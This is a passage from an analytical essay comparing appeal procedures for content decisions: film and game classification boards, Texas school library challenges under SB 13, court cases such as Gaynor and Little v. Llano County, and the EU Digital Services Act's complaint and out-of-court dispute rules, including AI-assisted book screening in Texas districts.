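Researchers also disagree about who should have to prove what. Huang and Grote assume that the affected person must find the error. Hirsbrunner and colleagues think the operator of the AI system should have to show that its decision was fair and followed the relevant norms, much as *Freedman* required of the censor. The second view seems better for content decisions, because the platform knows which rule and evidence it used. Users can reasonably supply facts that only they know, but the platform should have to justify its decision first.

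### A chance to answer

Some facts do not appear in the material under review. If the BBFC is worried about how a film-maker treated an animal, watching the film again may not settle the matter. The BBFC therefore normally lets the company present evidence about the filming before making a final decision.

*Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms under EU law, objected that users could not attach documents to their appeals to Meta, for instance to prove that a Facebook page belonged to them. A shop owner whom Meta mistook for an impostor might have had registration papers but no way to submit them.

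### A reviewer who can change the outcome

Meta refused the Bay Area woman's appeal in less than a minute. She had a formal right to a review, but it is hard to believe that anyone examined her account in that time. A reporter had to step in for her, and the press also succeeded for Native American users where their individual appeals had failed. Most people who lose an account cannot count on a journalist's help.

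A reviewer needs enough authority to fix the error. Restoring one account can help its owner, but if the software will suspend the next person for the same reason, someone must also be able to correct the software. Human involvement can also make a decision harder to understand. Huang and Grote point out that when a person decides with a model's advice, the user has to know both what the model recommended and what the person did with that advice.

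### The *Gender Queer* case

Reviewers must also consider the submissions they receive, which was the main issue in an Australian dispute over *Gender Queer*, Maia Kobabe's graphic memoir about growing up non-binary and asexual. In April 2023 the Classification Board rated the book Unrestricted and advised that it was not recommended for readers under 15. Bernard Gaynor, who was campaigning against the book, applied to the Classification Review Board, a separate body that can decide afresh. He objected most to a panel drawn in the style of an ancient Greek vase, which he said depicted a man and a boy in a sexual act. In July 2023 a majority of the Review Board kept the rating.

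The Review Board had invited public comments. In its written reasons, it described the comments in favour of restricting or refusing the book as overwhelmingly hostile to LGBTQIA+ people. It gave them little weight because it saw little evidence that their writers had read the book. Gaynor took the case to the Federal Court of Australia.

In *Gaynor v Minister for Communications*, Justice Jackman (2024) went through the 611 submissions, which came from about 9,000 people and included 82 emails that each carried 100 names. He counted 576 against the rating and 35 in favour. Even on a generous reading, only 66 of the 576, or about 11.5%, fitted the Review Board's description. Most objected that the book tolerated or promoted paedophilia. The judge concluded that the Board's majority could not have read and understood the submissions.

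The government argued that the Review Board had no duty to consider public comments. Jackman replied that, once it had treated them as relevant, it could not ignore or misunderstand them. He found that the Review Board had made a similar error with a letter from Lesley-anne Ey, a lecturer in child protection. Ey had objected that the panel depicted a child and that it depicted a teacher with his student, which she considered wrong even between adults. The Review Board had answered only the objection about age.

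In October 2024 the court set the decision aside and ordered the Review Board to conduct the review again, but did not decide what rating the book should have. The judge was surprised that the Review Board saw no child in the panel, but Gaynor had not argued that this conclusion was so unreasonable that no decision-maker could have reached it. Gaynor could win a new review only because the Review Board had published its reasons. If it had announced only a rating, he could not have compared its description of the submissions with the submissions themselves.

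Three members who had not taken part in the first review met in January 2025. The first panel had heard oral submissions from Gaynor and from Australia's library association. The new panel refused Gaynor's request to speak because it thought the written material had made the issues clear. It did not invite new public comments, but it read all 837 pages of the earlier ones. The panel unanimously kept the same rating in the Classification Review Board's *Decision and reasons for decision* (2025), dated 19 April.

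The new panel still doubted that the comments represented public opinion, but it gave reasons that matched what people had written. About 50 submissions appeared to copy points from an email that Gaynor had sent to his subscribers. Thousands of other people had signed a petition whose web page showed the disputed comic panel, and they might have seen nothing else of the book. The new panel also answered Ey's second objection, finding that nothing in the picture established that the two figures were a teacher and his student.

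On the main question, the panel thought the drawing too stylised to establish anyone's age, and did not accept that it depicted a minor. It added that the rating would stand even if the smaller figure did appear to be under 18, because the drawing was not explicit and formed part of a serious account of the author's sexuality.

Gaynor had a right to a proper review but not to the rating he wanted. He waited almost two years from his first application for an adequate answer, and the Review Board missed the legal deadline for the rehearing, according to the annual reports of the Classification Board and Classification Review Board. The refusal to hear him in person is more debatable. Written submissions can give someone a fair chance to answer, but only if the reviewers read them, and the case was reheard because the first panel had not.

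### Articles 17 and 20 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) turns most of these conditions into legal duties for online platforms. Article 17 covers notice, the rule and the evidence. A service that restricts a user's content or account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms must send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. This applies to demotion as well as removal. The statement must include:

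- what the restriction is, and where relevant how long it lasts and in which countries it applies;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision;
- whether the service used automated means to detect the content or make the decision;
- the law or contract term at issue, and why the content breaks it;
- how the user can seek redress.

The duty has exceptions, including for deceptive high-volume commercial content, and it applies only if the service has the user's electronic contact details.

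Article 20 requires platforms to let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must also send the user a reasoned answer. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. Small companies are generally exempt. A dissatisfied user can also take the dispute to an independent body under Article 21.

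Despite the ban on purely automated answers, a platform may still let a model sort the complaints and recommend outcomes, and the law does not set a minimum time for a human to spend on each complaint. If an employee approves hundreds of recommendations an hour, the platform can argue that a human was involved, although the user has gained very little.

Hirsbrunner and colleagues describe Kaminski and Urban's distinction between *contestation rules* and *contestation standards*. A rule sets out the procedure in advance, such as deadlines and formal requirements, while a standard establishes a right to contest and leaves the details to later decision-makers. The EU's data protection law uses a standard for some automated decisions, giving people a right to human intervention and to contest the decision. Article 20 is closer to a rule on the six months and the absence of fees, but it requires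 only "timely" handling of complaints, with no set number of days.

### The Commission's case against Meta

The Commission opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024 and published preliminary findings in October 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The Commission criticised both the appeal process and the tools for reporting illegal content, which took users between 11 and 20 clicks to reach.

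On 30 November 2026 the European Commission accepted Meta's proposed changes and made them legally binding, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to introduce them. People who want to challenge a removal or demotion will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). The reporting tools will take two clicks to reach.

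Meta avoided a possible fine by making these commitments. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case was not a finding that Meta complied with all the rules on reporting content. The Commission can open new proceedings, but it currently has none against Meta on content moderation or complaints. Other parts of the original case, including the visibility of political content, remain open.

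The text box and attachments fix a defect, since a user could hardly prove ownership of a page without documents, but they leave open who will read those documents. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored monitors online censorship, has asked Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and what part automation will play. Her group recorded more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them from EU countries, and account holders told it that their attempts to get redress under the DSA had mostly failed. The group hears mainly from people who have had problems, so its figures can't establish how often appeals fail overall. Dimitratou also wants the Commission to press Meta for fixed deadlines for lifting wrongful bans, which the commitments on text and files would not provide.

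### How users experience appeals

A better appeal form may not make people feel better about the decision. In 2020, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios published a large online experiment that compared several kinds of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeal designs made participants see the automated decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their appeals, participants disputed the decision itself, but also the use of automation and the aims of moderation, which an appeal against one removal cannot do much to change. The experiment measured perceptions, however, and an appeal that people dislike may still correct mistakes.

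*‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok content* (Are, 2024) draws on interviews with people who had lost posts or accounts, among them activists, sex workers and sex educators. They found the automated appeals opaque and unjust, and transgender users and sex workers faced particularly serious barriers to recovering their accounts. The paper also reports that weaknesses in the process left room for fraud and scams. Such interviews can reveal problems that a count of successful appeals would miss, but not how common those problems are.

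In June 2020, Vaccaro and colleagues ran nine online workshops asking 33 people what they would build instead. The participants were people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists, groups that moderation had often harmed. About two thirds had experienced moderation themselves or heard about it from a friend. Their designs mainly aimed to improve communication, treat users with more compassion, and give groups like theirs more representation in the system. A platform could improve communication by sending better notices and reasons. To improve representation, it would have to give outsiders some influence over the rules and the software, which an individual appeal does not normally offer.

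## Who may object, and what library challenges show

Even a well-designed appeal helps only the people who are allowed to use it. *Standing* is the right to start a challenge or an appeal. Reviewers mostly correct the errors that people bring to them, so the rules on standing affect which errors get corrected.

Film boards usually hear appeals from distributors. A distributor will contest a rating that shrinks its audience, but has no reason to complain that the board was too lenient. Film appeals therefore tend to correct ratings that are too strict. There are exceptions. A campaigner started the Australian review of the book *Gender Queer*, though he had neither written nor published it.

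In libraries, the person who objects usually wants a book removed. The readers who would lose access to it seldom take part. Many don't know about the dispute, and a pupil who has never seen the book on the shelf won't notice that it is gone.

Suppose a school district keeps 50 books that its rules exclude and removes 50 that its rules allow. People challenge 40% of the first group but only 2% of the second. Even if the reviewers decide every case correctly, they will remove 20 books and restore one, leaving 30 wrongly on the shelves and 49 wrongly off them. Better reviewers would not help, because nobody has challenged the remaining decisions. If the district told readers about removals and 20% of the wrongful ones led to an appeal, the reviewers would restore ten books instead of one.

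### How a library challenge works

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 13* (SB 13), which took effect in September 2025, sets a procedure for handling challenges to school library books. It resembles the usual American procedure, except that pupils cannot access a challenged book during the review.

The challenger first fills in a form that asks how the book violates the state's library standards. This screens out complaints too vague to answer and gives the reviewers a specific claim to check.

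Only a parent of a pupil in the district, a district employee or a resident may file the form. This rule stops a national group from sending challenges to every district in the state, but a resident can still submit that group's list. One determined person can also create a lot of work. Strong's *Mapping One Semester of Texas School Book Bans* reports that the San Marcos library council had rejected every challenge from one community member by the middle of the 2025–26 school year.

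If the district has a library advisory council, the council then studies the challenge and recommends what to do. It has at least five members, and most of the voting members must be parents who don't work for the district. Librarians and teachers can join only as non-voting members. An earlier draft of the bill also allowed pupils to be non-voting members, but legislators removed that provision (Senate Research Center, *Bill Analysis*, 2025). The council must announce its meetings 72 hours ahead and record them, which makes it harder to settle a challenge privately.

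In the usual procedure, the committee reads the whole book, so that one shocking page doesn't decide the matter. SB 13's rules on challenges don't require anyone to read the book. The school board must consider the council's advice, the book's suitability for the age group and any reviews by academic experts.

Most libraries leave a book on the shelf during a review, so a challenger cannot get a temporary ban just by filing a form. Under SB 13, however, pupils lose access until the district acts. The district has five days to send the challenge to the council, the council has 90 days to make a recommendation, and the board then decides at its next open meeting. One resident can therefore keep a book from every pupil for more than three months. The rule makes some sense for a book that would harm children, but it applies equally to weak or baseless complaints.

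Anyone who may file a challenge may also appeal to the elected school board against the district's response. This prevents an employee or committee from making the final decision. On paper, it also lets a resident who wants the book back appeal. But the board also decides the original challenge, so the appeal may go to the same people. The right covers only responses to a written challenge, so this part of the law gives nobody an appeal if staff remove a book on their own initiative.

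The last step limits repeat challenges, so that a campaigner can't keep filing until the board gives in. If the board keeps a book, it need not act on another challenge to it for two years. The law does not forbid new challenges during that time, although the Senate Research Center calls the rule a moratorium. The law also bars pupils from a challenged book until the district acts. Read literally, it could let a new challenge block access to a book the board had just cleared, while leaving the board free to ignore the complaint. A sensible board would dismiss such a challenge at once. The law has no matching rule for reconsidering a book that has been removed.

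### What the figures count

The American Library Association (ALA), which represents librarians, and PEN America, a free-expression group, publish the main American figures. Both campaign against book removals. Italie (2026), in *PEN America*, explains that their totals differ partly because PEN also counts temporary removals, while the ALA counts only permanent ones.

| | ALA | PEN America |
|---|---|---|
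| **Institutions** | Public, school and academic libraries | Public schools |
| **Latest period** | Calendar year 2025 | School year 2025–26 |
| **Bans** | 5,668 removals, plus 920 restrictions | 11,982 |
| **Different titles** | 4,235 challenged | 7,370 banned |

The American Library Association (ALA) figures for removals and restrictions come from Particle.news' *ALA Reports Record Book Bans in 2025 as Coordinated Challenges Surge*. According to the ALA's *Censorship by the Numbers*, the number of titles challenged in 2025 was the second highest on record, five below the 2023 peak.

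The two counts also appear to be moving in opposite directions. The ALA recorded 713 censorship attempts in 2025, down from 821 a year earlier, and 487 of the 2025 attempts concerned books, according to American Libraries' *ALA Releases State of America’s Libraries 2026 Report* (2026). PEN's total rose by 74% from the previous school year, for which School Library Journal's *PEN America Releases Latest Public Schools Book Ban Report* gives 6,870 bans. The two periods only partly overlap. A single attempt can also cover hundreds of books, and a district that audits its own shelves can remove many books without receiving any challenge. The number of attempts can therefore fall while the number of removals rises.

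Pressure groups and government officials started 92% of the challenges the ALA recorded in 2025, and individual parents started less than 3%. Each attempt against books challenged nearly nine titles on average, which suggests that many challengers submit lists. Bans are concentrated in a small share of the country's roughly 13,000 school districts. Hershberger (2026), in *School Book Bans Hit Record High Last Year*, reports that PEN found them in 114 districts, mostly in Florida and Texas. Those districts averaged about 105 bans each.

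These figures show that the number of challenges is a poor measure of how many parents object. They don't show that the challengers were wrong about any particular book, since an organised group can find a book that breaks the rules, just as a parent can.

### Parents, elected boards and librarians

Supporters of SB 13 argue that a school library is different from a bookshop because its audience is always children. The sponsor's statement in the Senate Research Center's analysis compares school libraries with American television, which may not show indecent material when children are likely to be watching. Parents know their own children, and voters pay for the books. Voters can replace trustees whose choices they dislike, but they can't vote out a librarian. Librarians also make value judgements when they choose what to buy, so leaving the decision to them doesn't make it neutral.

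The argument for professional selection is that librarians are trained to judge a book as a whole and for a wide range of readers. Stroshane (2026), in *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections*, a post for the ALA, adds that removing a book because of one parent's beliefs takes the choice away from every other parent. Texas AFT's *SB 13 Deep Dive Into New School Library Restrictions* reports that more than 6,000 trustees, superintendents and administrators signed a letter of concern about the bill. The teachers' union also warns that the law encourages schools to censor themselves in advance.

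SB 13 already lets parents list books that their own child may not borrow. This weakens the parental argument for removal, since objecting parents can protect their own child without deciding for other children. The argument for elected control is stronger, because a community can reasonably set the criteria for a library it pays for. Trustees still need to know what is in a book, though, to apply those criteria to it.

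Default settings also determine what pupils can read when parents do nothing. In Cy-Fair, a Texas district with more than 114,000 pupils, the defaults exclude pupils from over 10,000 books. Only about 10% of pupils had wider access in 2025–26, according to the Texas Freedom to Read Project's *News & Updates*. The figure doesn't show whether the remaining pupils' parents wanted the restrictions or never saw the form.

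Local parents don't always side with the state. In August 2026 Texas's lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, claimed that 80% of districts were not complying with SB 13 (Ardary, 2026, *Patrick to Texas school districts*). He also threatened the funding of any district that held one of 2,266 listed books, according to Stroshane. The trustees in Lubbock nevertheless stood by their parent-led council (Burt, 2026, *As activists, lawmakers call on public schools to remove books from libraries*). If councils exist to provide local control, state officials undermine it when they penalise a district for following its council's advice.

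SB 13 remains in force and may become stricter. Patrick plans to lower the performance ratings of schools that violate it (Serrano, 2026, *Dan Patrick*). At a hearing in October 2026, state senators hinted that they might strengthen the law (Zeeble, 2026, *Texas senators discuss tightening school library book law*). The next legislative session begins in January 2027.

### *Little v. Llano County*

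Readers may go to court when a library removes a book. In 2022, seven library patrons sued Llano County, Texas, which has about 21,000 people, after its public library removed 17 books. These included a history of the Ku Klux Klan, a sex-education book and several picture books about farting. Four residents had led the complaints about the books. The county commissioners then dissolved the library board and appointed all four to a new one, according to the majority opinion on appeal in *Little v. Llano County* (Duncan, 2025).

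The county said it had been weeding the collection in the ordinary way. The trial judge found that officials had probably wanted to suppress particular views in removing the books, and ordered the county to return them. A panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reduced the order to eight books. In May 2025 the full court reversed the order by 10 votes to 7 and dismissed the free-speech claims.

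The ten judges held that the right to receive information doesn't let a reader challenge a library's choice of books. They doubted that courts could find a workable test, since a library may remove a book for being outdated, inaccurate or badly written. They also pointed out that a disappointed patron can buy the book or borrow it elsewhere. Seven of the ten also called a library's selection government speech, which the First Amendment doesn't restrict. Cahill's *Fifth Circuit Holds That Government Speech Doctrine Applies* (2025) presents this as the court's holding, but the seven were not a majority of the 17 judges.

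Judge Higginson, whose dissent appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit* (2025), thought the evidence pointed to politically motivated removal and that the case should go to trial. He relied on *Board of Education v. Pico*, a 1982 case about school libraries in which a plurality of the Supreme Court said officials may not remove books to suppress ideas. He thought this principle applied even more strongly to public libraries, which have no duty to instil values in adults.

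On 8 December 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Little v. Llano County*. This leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it. The Eighth Circuit had rejected the government-speech argument in a 2024 case about Iowa's school libraries, so the law still differs between regions.

The patrons had legal standing because they had tried to borrow the books and failed. They lost because the court recognised no right they could enforce. The Fifth Circuit also overruled its own 1995 decision allowing pupils to challenge removals from school libraries. Stroshane argues that removing books for political or moral reasons is unconstitutional under *Pico*, but a reader in Texas can no longer count on that argument. Readers there depend mainly on local procedure and elections, so it matters a great deal that SB 13 offers no appeal when nobody has filed a challenge.

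### Chatbots that choose books for removal

In 2023, officials in Mason City, Iowa, used ChatGPT to help comply with a new state law. They asked it whether particular books contained a description or depiction of a sex act, and it wrongly identified three as containing one, according to K-12 Dive. Patel (2023) warned in *Using AI to Comply With Book Bans Makes Those Laws More Dangerous* that such tools flag too many books.

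Texas districts have since used AI on a larger scale. beSpacific's *Texas schools are using AI to screen library books* reports that ChatGPT flagged 57 titles for the Pearland district, including a graphic-novel version of *Lord of the Flies*. A nervous administrator may treat a flag as a decision to remove the book, although it isn't one.

In Leander, administrators had AI measure classroom texts against a rubric that covered "DEI content" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They then told teachers to remove 40 books, including *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Nobody had filed a formal challenge, according to *Texas School Administrators Use A.I. To Ban Books*, so there was no decision on a challenge to appeal. *A Texas District Has Just Banned Students from Secondary School Libraries* reports that all but four of the books had returned within about two weeks. Under the counting rules above, PEN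 could record 40 bans in Leander and the ALA at most four.

The New Braunfels district went much further. In October 2025 its board closed all middle and high school libraries to check their books against SB 13, then reopened them after a public outcry. According to K-12 Dive's description of the district's internal log, the district removed or restricted about 1,500 books or moved them to older age groups. It had reviewed, or planned to review, more than 3,000 books with AI. The books pulled from high schools included memoirs by Barack and Michelle Obama and three titles by Jane Austen.

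The district's public list had only about 450 titles, according to KSAT's *Records show New Braunfels ISD pulling, restricting more books* (2026). A campaign group discovered the rest through a public records request. A parent who relied on the public list would not have known to dispute the others.

Some of this software checks books' titles rather than their contents. Bookmarked, a company that works with at least 150 Texas districts, told K-12 Dive that its product compared titles with online complaints and lists of books banned elsewhere. Staff made the final decision. The company planned a version for August 2026 that would check the content itself. Without such a check, a removal in one place can become a reason for a removal in another. PEN has described a snowball effect of this kind, according to Common Dreams. Although the residence requirement stops an activist in Florida from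 filing a challenge in a Texas district, the software can still lead staff there to review a book because it is on a Florida list.

Giving the system the full text would not solve everything, because its answer also depends on how the question is worded. Stroshane asked ChatGPT to summarise the educational merits of the books on Patrick's list, and got favourable answers even for the ones Patrick disliked most. Stroshane calls this an objective legal standard, but asking for a book's merits assumes it has some, so the prompt can easily steer the result. A fairer method would ask the same neutral question about every book, supply the text and publish the prompt with the answer. Someone would still have to decide whether a sexual passage makes the whole book unsuitable.

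### Mass reporting on platforms

Platforms have a similar problem with *mass reporting*, in which a group files many complaints about the same person to try to get that person's posts or account removed. In December 2021, Meta said it had shut down a network in Vietnam that used false reports against critics of the government. It had filed hundreds of complaints against some targets and thousands against others.

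Repeated reports can get a harmless post removed even if the reviewers are careful. Suppose each review has a 2% chance of wrongly removing the post. If 50 reports lead to 50 independent reviews, the chance that at least one removes it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the platform combines the reports into one case, the chance stays at 2%. In practice the reviews are not fully independent, especially if the same classifier scores the post each time, so the increase would be smaller. A platform can still prevent most of it by grouping duplicate reports and keeping its decision unless someone supplies new evidence.

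The complaint procedure in Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act is open both to users whose posts a platform removed and to people whose reports it rejected. Article 16 resembles the library form because it requires platforms to make it easy for people reporting illegal content to give its exact location, the reasons they think it illegal and, in most cases, their name and email address.

Under Article 23, if someone frequently submits manifestly unfounded reports or complaints, the platform must warn them and then stop handling their reports and complaints for a reasonable period. It must judge each case individually, considering the number of unfounded reports, their share of the person's total, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intent. The article also requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content.

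This should work against one person who files hundreds of bad reports. It is weaker against a thousand people who file one each, because none of them files frequently. The platform would have to recognise the campaign from its timing, repeated wording or links between accounts. Even then, the platform should look at the post, since many people may also report a real threat at the same time.

### Which library rules platforms can use

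A platform can easily adopt the written form, and software can check that the person has named a rule and pointed to the relevant part of the post. The limit on repeat challenges would also work well on a platform, and it should protect users more clearly than SB 13 protects books. A new report without new evidence should not hide a post that a reviewer has just cleared. The platform needs an exception for changed circumstances, such as when people start using a joke about a politician to organise an attack.

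Keeping the material available during review is a good default for most disputed posts, but not for credible threats or intimate images. Reviewing the whole work is harder for a platform, because it can't assign five people to each reported video the way a library can give a committee a week to read a novel. It can at least show the reviewer the full post, the caption and the conversation around it.

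The residence requirement depends on a small community in which staff can check an address and see who is filing most of the challenges. A global platform has no equivalent of a resident, and one person can open many accounts. Requiring identity documents from everyone who files a report would discourage people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as a woman reporting a violent former partner. It would be safer to limit the number of reports from new accounts and give less weight to reports from people whose earlier ones were unfounded. These limits should not delay a report of an immediate threat, which may come from someone who has never reported anything.

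## Independent appeal bodies and what they decide

A Texas school board can end up hearing an appeal against its own decision to remove a book. An independent appeal body avoids this by giving the case to people who have no reason to defend the original decision.

Few appeal bodies are independent in every respect, so it helps to check each aspect separately. Members may favour whoever appoints them. Funders may gain influence over the body, and high fees can deter people from appealing. The reviewers need to see the disputed material, which sometimes only the original decision-maker can supply. If their ruling isn't binding, the decision-maker can ignore it.

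The standard that reviewers apply also matters. Some bodies decide the case afresh and replace the original decision if theirs differs. Others step in only if the original decision was clearly wrong, so they can disagree with a rating and still leave it in place.

| | CARA Appeals Board, US | Video Appeals Committee, Britain | Classification Review Board, Australia | Appeals Centre Europe, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
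| **Who chooses the members** | Mostly studios and cinema companies | The BBFC, from its own advisory panel | The Governor-General, on a minister's recommendation | The centre hires its own staff; a national regulator certifies it |
| **Who pays** | The appellant pays a small fee | The appellant pays £2,500 plus tax, refunded if it wins | The applicant pays part, the government the rest | Platforms pay fees; users pay nothing |
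| **What reviewers see** | The whole film and a short debate | The work and written arguments | The work and submissions | The post, if the platform supplies it or it is still online |
| **How they decide** | Clear error, by a two-thirds vote | Afresh, by majority | Afresh, by majority | Whether the platform followed its own rules |
| **Is the ruling binding?** | Yes, within a voluntary scheme | Yes, subject to the courts | Yes, subject to the courts | No |

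### CARA's Appeals Board

CARA's raters are not allowed any other tie to the entertainment industry, but most members of its Appeals Board work in the industry. Under the Motion Picture Association's rules, each MPA member company names three representatives, and up to eight cinema companies name up to three each. Independent producers and distributors also have seats, as do up to four outside organisations that know what American parents consider suitable for children. A hearing normally needs at least nine members, including three from the studio side and three from the cinema side.

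Members may not take part in an appeal if their company has an interest in the film or if anything else could materially affect their judgement. No company gets more than one vote. But an executive who votes on a rival's film today may bring an appeal of their own next year, which gives members some reason to be lenient with one another. Cinema owners may be stricter, since their staff have to turn children away and deal with the parents.

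Appealing is cheap and fairly quick. The fee is a tenth of what the distributor paid for the rating, with a minimum of $250. The distributor must appeal at least 25 business days before the film opens, and the hearing must finish at least two weeks before the opening. So a distributor that wins its appeal doesn't miss its release date, unlike exhibitors under Maryland's censors. The distributor can ask only for the next less restrictive rating, so a film rated NC-17 can become an R but not a PG-13.

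Members first watch the film. Each side then speaks for up to 15 minutes and replies for up to 10. Members ask questions and vote by secret ballot. The film-maker can attend, but a lawyer hired for the hearing can't. The hearing is closed to the press, and nobody may record it. The chair tells both sides the vote count, but the rules don't require written reasons, so later appellants learn little from the result.

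An appellant can argue from CARA's earlier ratings, for example that a fight is no bloodier than one in a film rated PG-13. It must name the other film three business days ahead. The board then receives a warning that each film is unique. Members should ignore the comparison if they haven't seen all of the other film, if the two films aren't comparable overall, or if parents' values have changed since. Earlier ratings count as evidence but not as binding precedent, so a film-maker can complain of inconsistent treatment, but the board doesn't have to repeat an old mistake. Neither side may mention ratings in other countries or the money a rating could cost.

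The voting rules strongly favour the original rating. Members may vote to overturn it only if they find it clearly inconsistent with CARA's standards, and two thirds of those voting must agree. Suppose nine members vote independently, and each has a 60% chance of finding the rating clearly wrong. The appellant would win about 73% of the time if five votes were enough, but only 48% of the time with six needed. Real members discuss the film first, so their votes aren't independent, but a rating can still stand when most members think it clearly wrong. In October 2022 the board upheld the NC-17 for *Infinity Pool* on a tied vote, according to CARA's *News & Research*.

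According to the MPAA (2018), now the MPA, CARA rated 29,791 films between 1968 and 2018. Distributors appealed 428 of the ratings, or 1.4%, and the Appeals Board overturned 165 of those, or 39%. The unappealed ratings weren't necessarily right, since a distributor may find it easier to cut a scene than to appeal.

CARA has announced six rulings since September 2019. The board overturned the R ratings of *The Banker* and *Asteroid City*. It upheld the *Infinity Pool* rating and the R ratings of *Military Wives*, *My Fake Boyfriend* and, in March 2024, *The 4:30 Movie*.

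### The *Manhunt 2* appeals

Britain's Video Appeals Committee hears appeals against the BBFC's decisions on discs, and in 2007 it also heard appeals about video games. It dates from the Video Recordings Act 1984, when distributors worried that the BBFC would otherwise judge its own decisions. The BBFC still oversaw appointments to the committee, according to *Censorship's Lack Of Appeal* (2022), an article in The Reprobate by a critic of British censorship.

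The games company Rockstar submitted *Manhunt 2* to the BBFC in 2007. The player controls Daniel Lamb, who escapes from a mental institution and kills the people hunting him, often by sneaking up on them with weapons such as an axe or a shard of glass. The BBFC had given the first *Manhunt* an 18 rating in 2003, but in June 2007 it refused to rate the sequel. BBFC's *Manhunt 2* quotes the board's objections to the game's "sustained and cumulative casual sadism" and to how little else the player could do.

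Rockstar had planned to release *Manhunt 2* in July. It had six weeks to appeal and did so at the last minute, according to GamesRadar's *Rockstar appeals Manhunt 2 ban*. Rockstar also submitted an edited version, which the BBFC refused in October.

Seven committee members heard Rockstar's appeal over the edited version of *Manhunt 2*. Rockstar's lawyer argued that this version was no more violent than games already on sale, including the first *Manhunt*, according to GameSpot's *Rockstar wins Manhunt 2 appeal*. The BBFC's lawyer replied that the board had to draw the line somewhere. The committee ruled for Rockstar by four votes to three on 10 December 2007, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports.

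The BBFC then asked the High Court for a judicial review. In such a review, the court checks whether the committee applied the law correctly, much as the Australian court did with *Gender Queer*, but doesn't choose the rating itself. In January 2008, Mr Justice Mitting found two errors and quashed the ruling, according to *R (on the application of British Board of Film Classification)*, a case summary by the barristers' chambers 5RB.

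The committee had asked whether the game would have a "devastating effect" on individuals or society. A minister had used that phrase in Parliament as an example of what the BBFC might refuse, but the law did not require it. The committee had also asked whether the game would actually cause harm, while the Act refers to harm that "may be" caused. Nobody can measure the effects of a game that has not gone on sale, so under the committee's test the BBFC could hardly have refused anything.

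In March 2008 the committee reconsidered the appeal under the correct test, and Rockstar again won by four votes to three. The BBFC's lawyers saw no realistic basis for another challenge, and its director, David Cooke, said in *VAC allow appeal on Manhunt 2* that the BBFC had "no alternative" but to give the game an 18. The original version remains banned.

The committee's ruling was binding, but Rockstar didn't get its certificate until about eight months after the planned release date, by which time the case had gone before the committee twice and the High Court once. Rockstar's total costs are unknown. The Reprobate puts the appeal fee before 2022 at £5,000 plus tax, refunded if the appeal succeeded, and lawyers' fees were extra. A BBFC representative told the trade magazine MCV that the court had given the BBFC a clearer legal test of harm for both films and games.

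No new appeal had followed by 2022, and the committee had heard only 18 since 1985. The BBFC attributed this to its effective internal reviews. The Reprobate blames the cost, and says the British distributor of *The Human Centipede 2* wanted to appeal against the film's ban and later cuts but dropped the plan for financial reasons. Both explanations are plausible, since a free internal review can settle many disputes and a small distributor may spend more on an outside appeal than it would earn from the disc. An internal review is also risky, because the BBFC looks at the work afresh and may give it a stricter rating.

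In 2022 the BBFC announced that it was halving its appeal fee to £2,500 plus tax. It also dropped the requirement for hearings in person and began choosing committee members from the child-welfare experts on its own advisory panel. The lower fee should help small distributors, but the other changes make the committee less independent. Its members already advise the BBFC, and their expertise is in child welfare although nearly all appeals have concerned works for adults. Distributors who argue only in writing can't question the BBFC's experts directly. According to The Reprobate, such questioning seems to have decided an earlier appeal that led Britain to legalise hardcore pornography.

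Distributors can't appeal to the committee about works that the BBFC has rated only for streaming or download. They can ask only for an internal review, so a distributor that releases a film online instead of on disc loses its outside appeal.

### Australia's Review Board

Australia's Classification Review Board is more separate from the body it reviews. The minister consults the states and territories before recommending members to the Governor-General, and members may serve no more than seven years. The board says it makes a fresh decision by majority and publishes a report.

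The two boards are still connected. The same government department provides staff for both, and Damien Power, the Review Board's deputy convenor, used to sit on the Classification Board. The Australian Government appointed a new convenor, four new members and Power to terms that all end on 31 December 2027, so one government could replace all six at once.

The Review Board completed two reviews in 2024–25, a year with more than 405,000 classification decisions, according to the annual reports of the Classification Board and Classification Review Board. It kept both the MA 15+ rating for *Gladiator II*, which Paramount had challenged, and the rating of *Gender Queer*.

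Approved tools and companies' own classifiers made nearly all of that year's decisions. The Classification Board received 193 complaints about ratings and content advice, including 48 about decisions by the tools. A complaint can prompt officials to check a tool's decision, but it doesn't start an independent review. The Review Board can examine a difficult work carefully when someone applies, but it hears two cases a year, too few to supervise the tools.

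### Article 21 and Appeals Centre Europe

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets platform users in the EU take a dispute to a body independent of the platform. National regulators certify these bodies, and users may choose among those that handle their kind of dispute. A dispute can concern either a removed post or a rejected report, as can a complaint to the platform itself. The platform must take part in good faith, but the body can't impose a solution on it. Both sides can still go to court.

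Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, covers six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Its staff first check that they can handle the dispute, then ask the platform for the content. If the platform sends it, they decide whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account.

If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may make a *default decision*, ruling for the user without reviewing the content. If the disputed post is still online, staff can instead open the link the user provided.

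Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* counts more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, with these results:

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision, no review | 7,378 | 72% |

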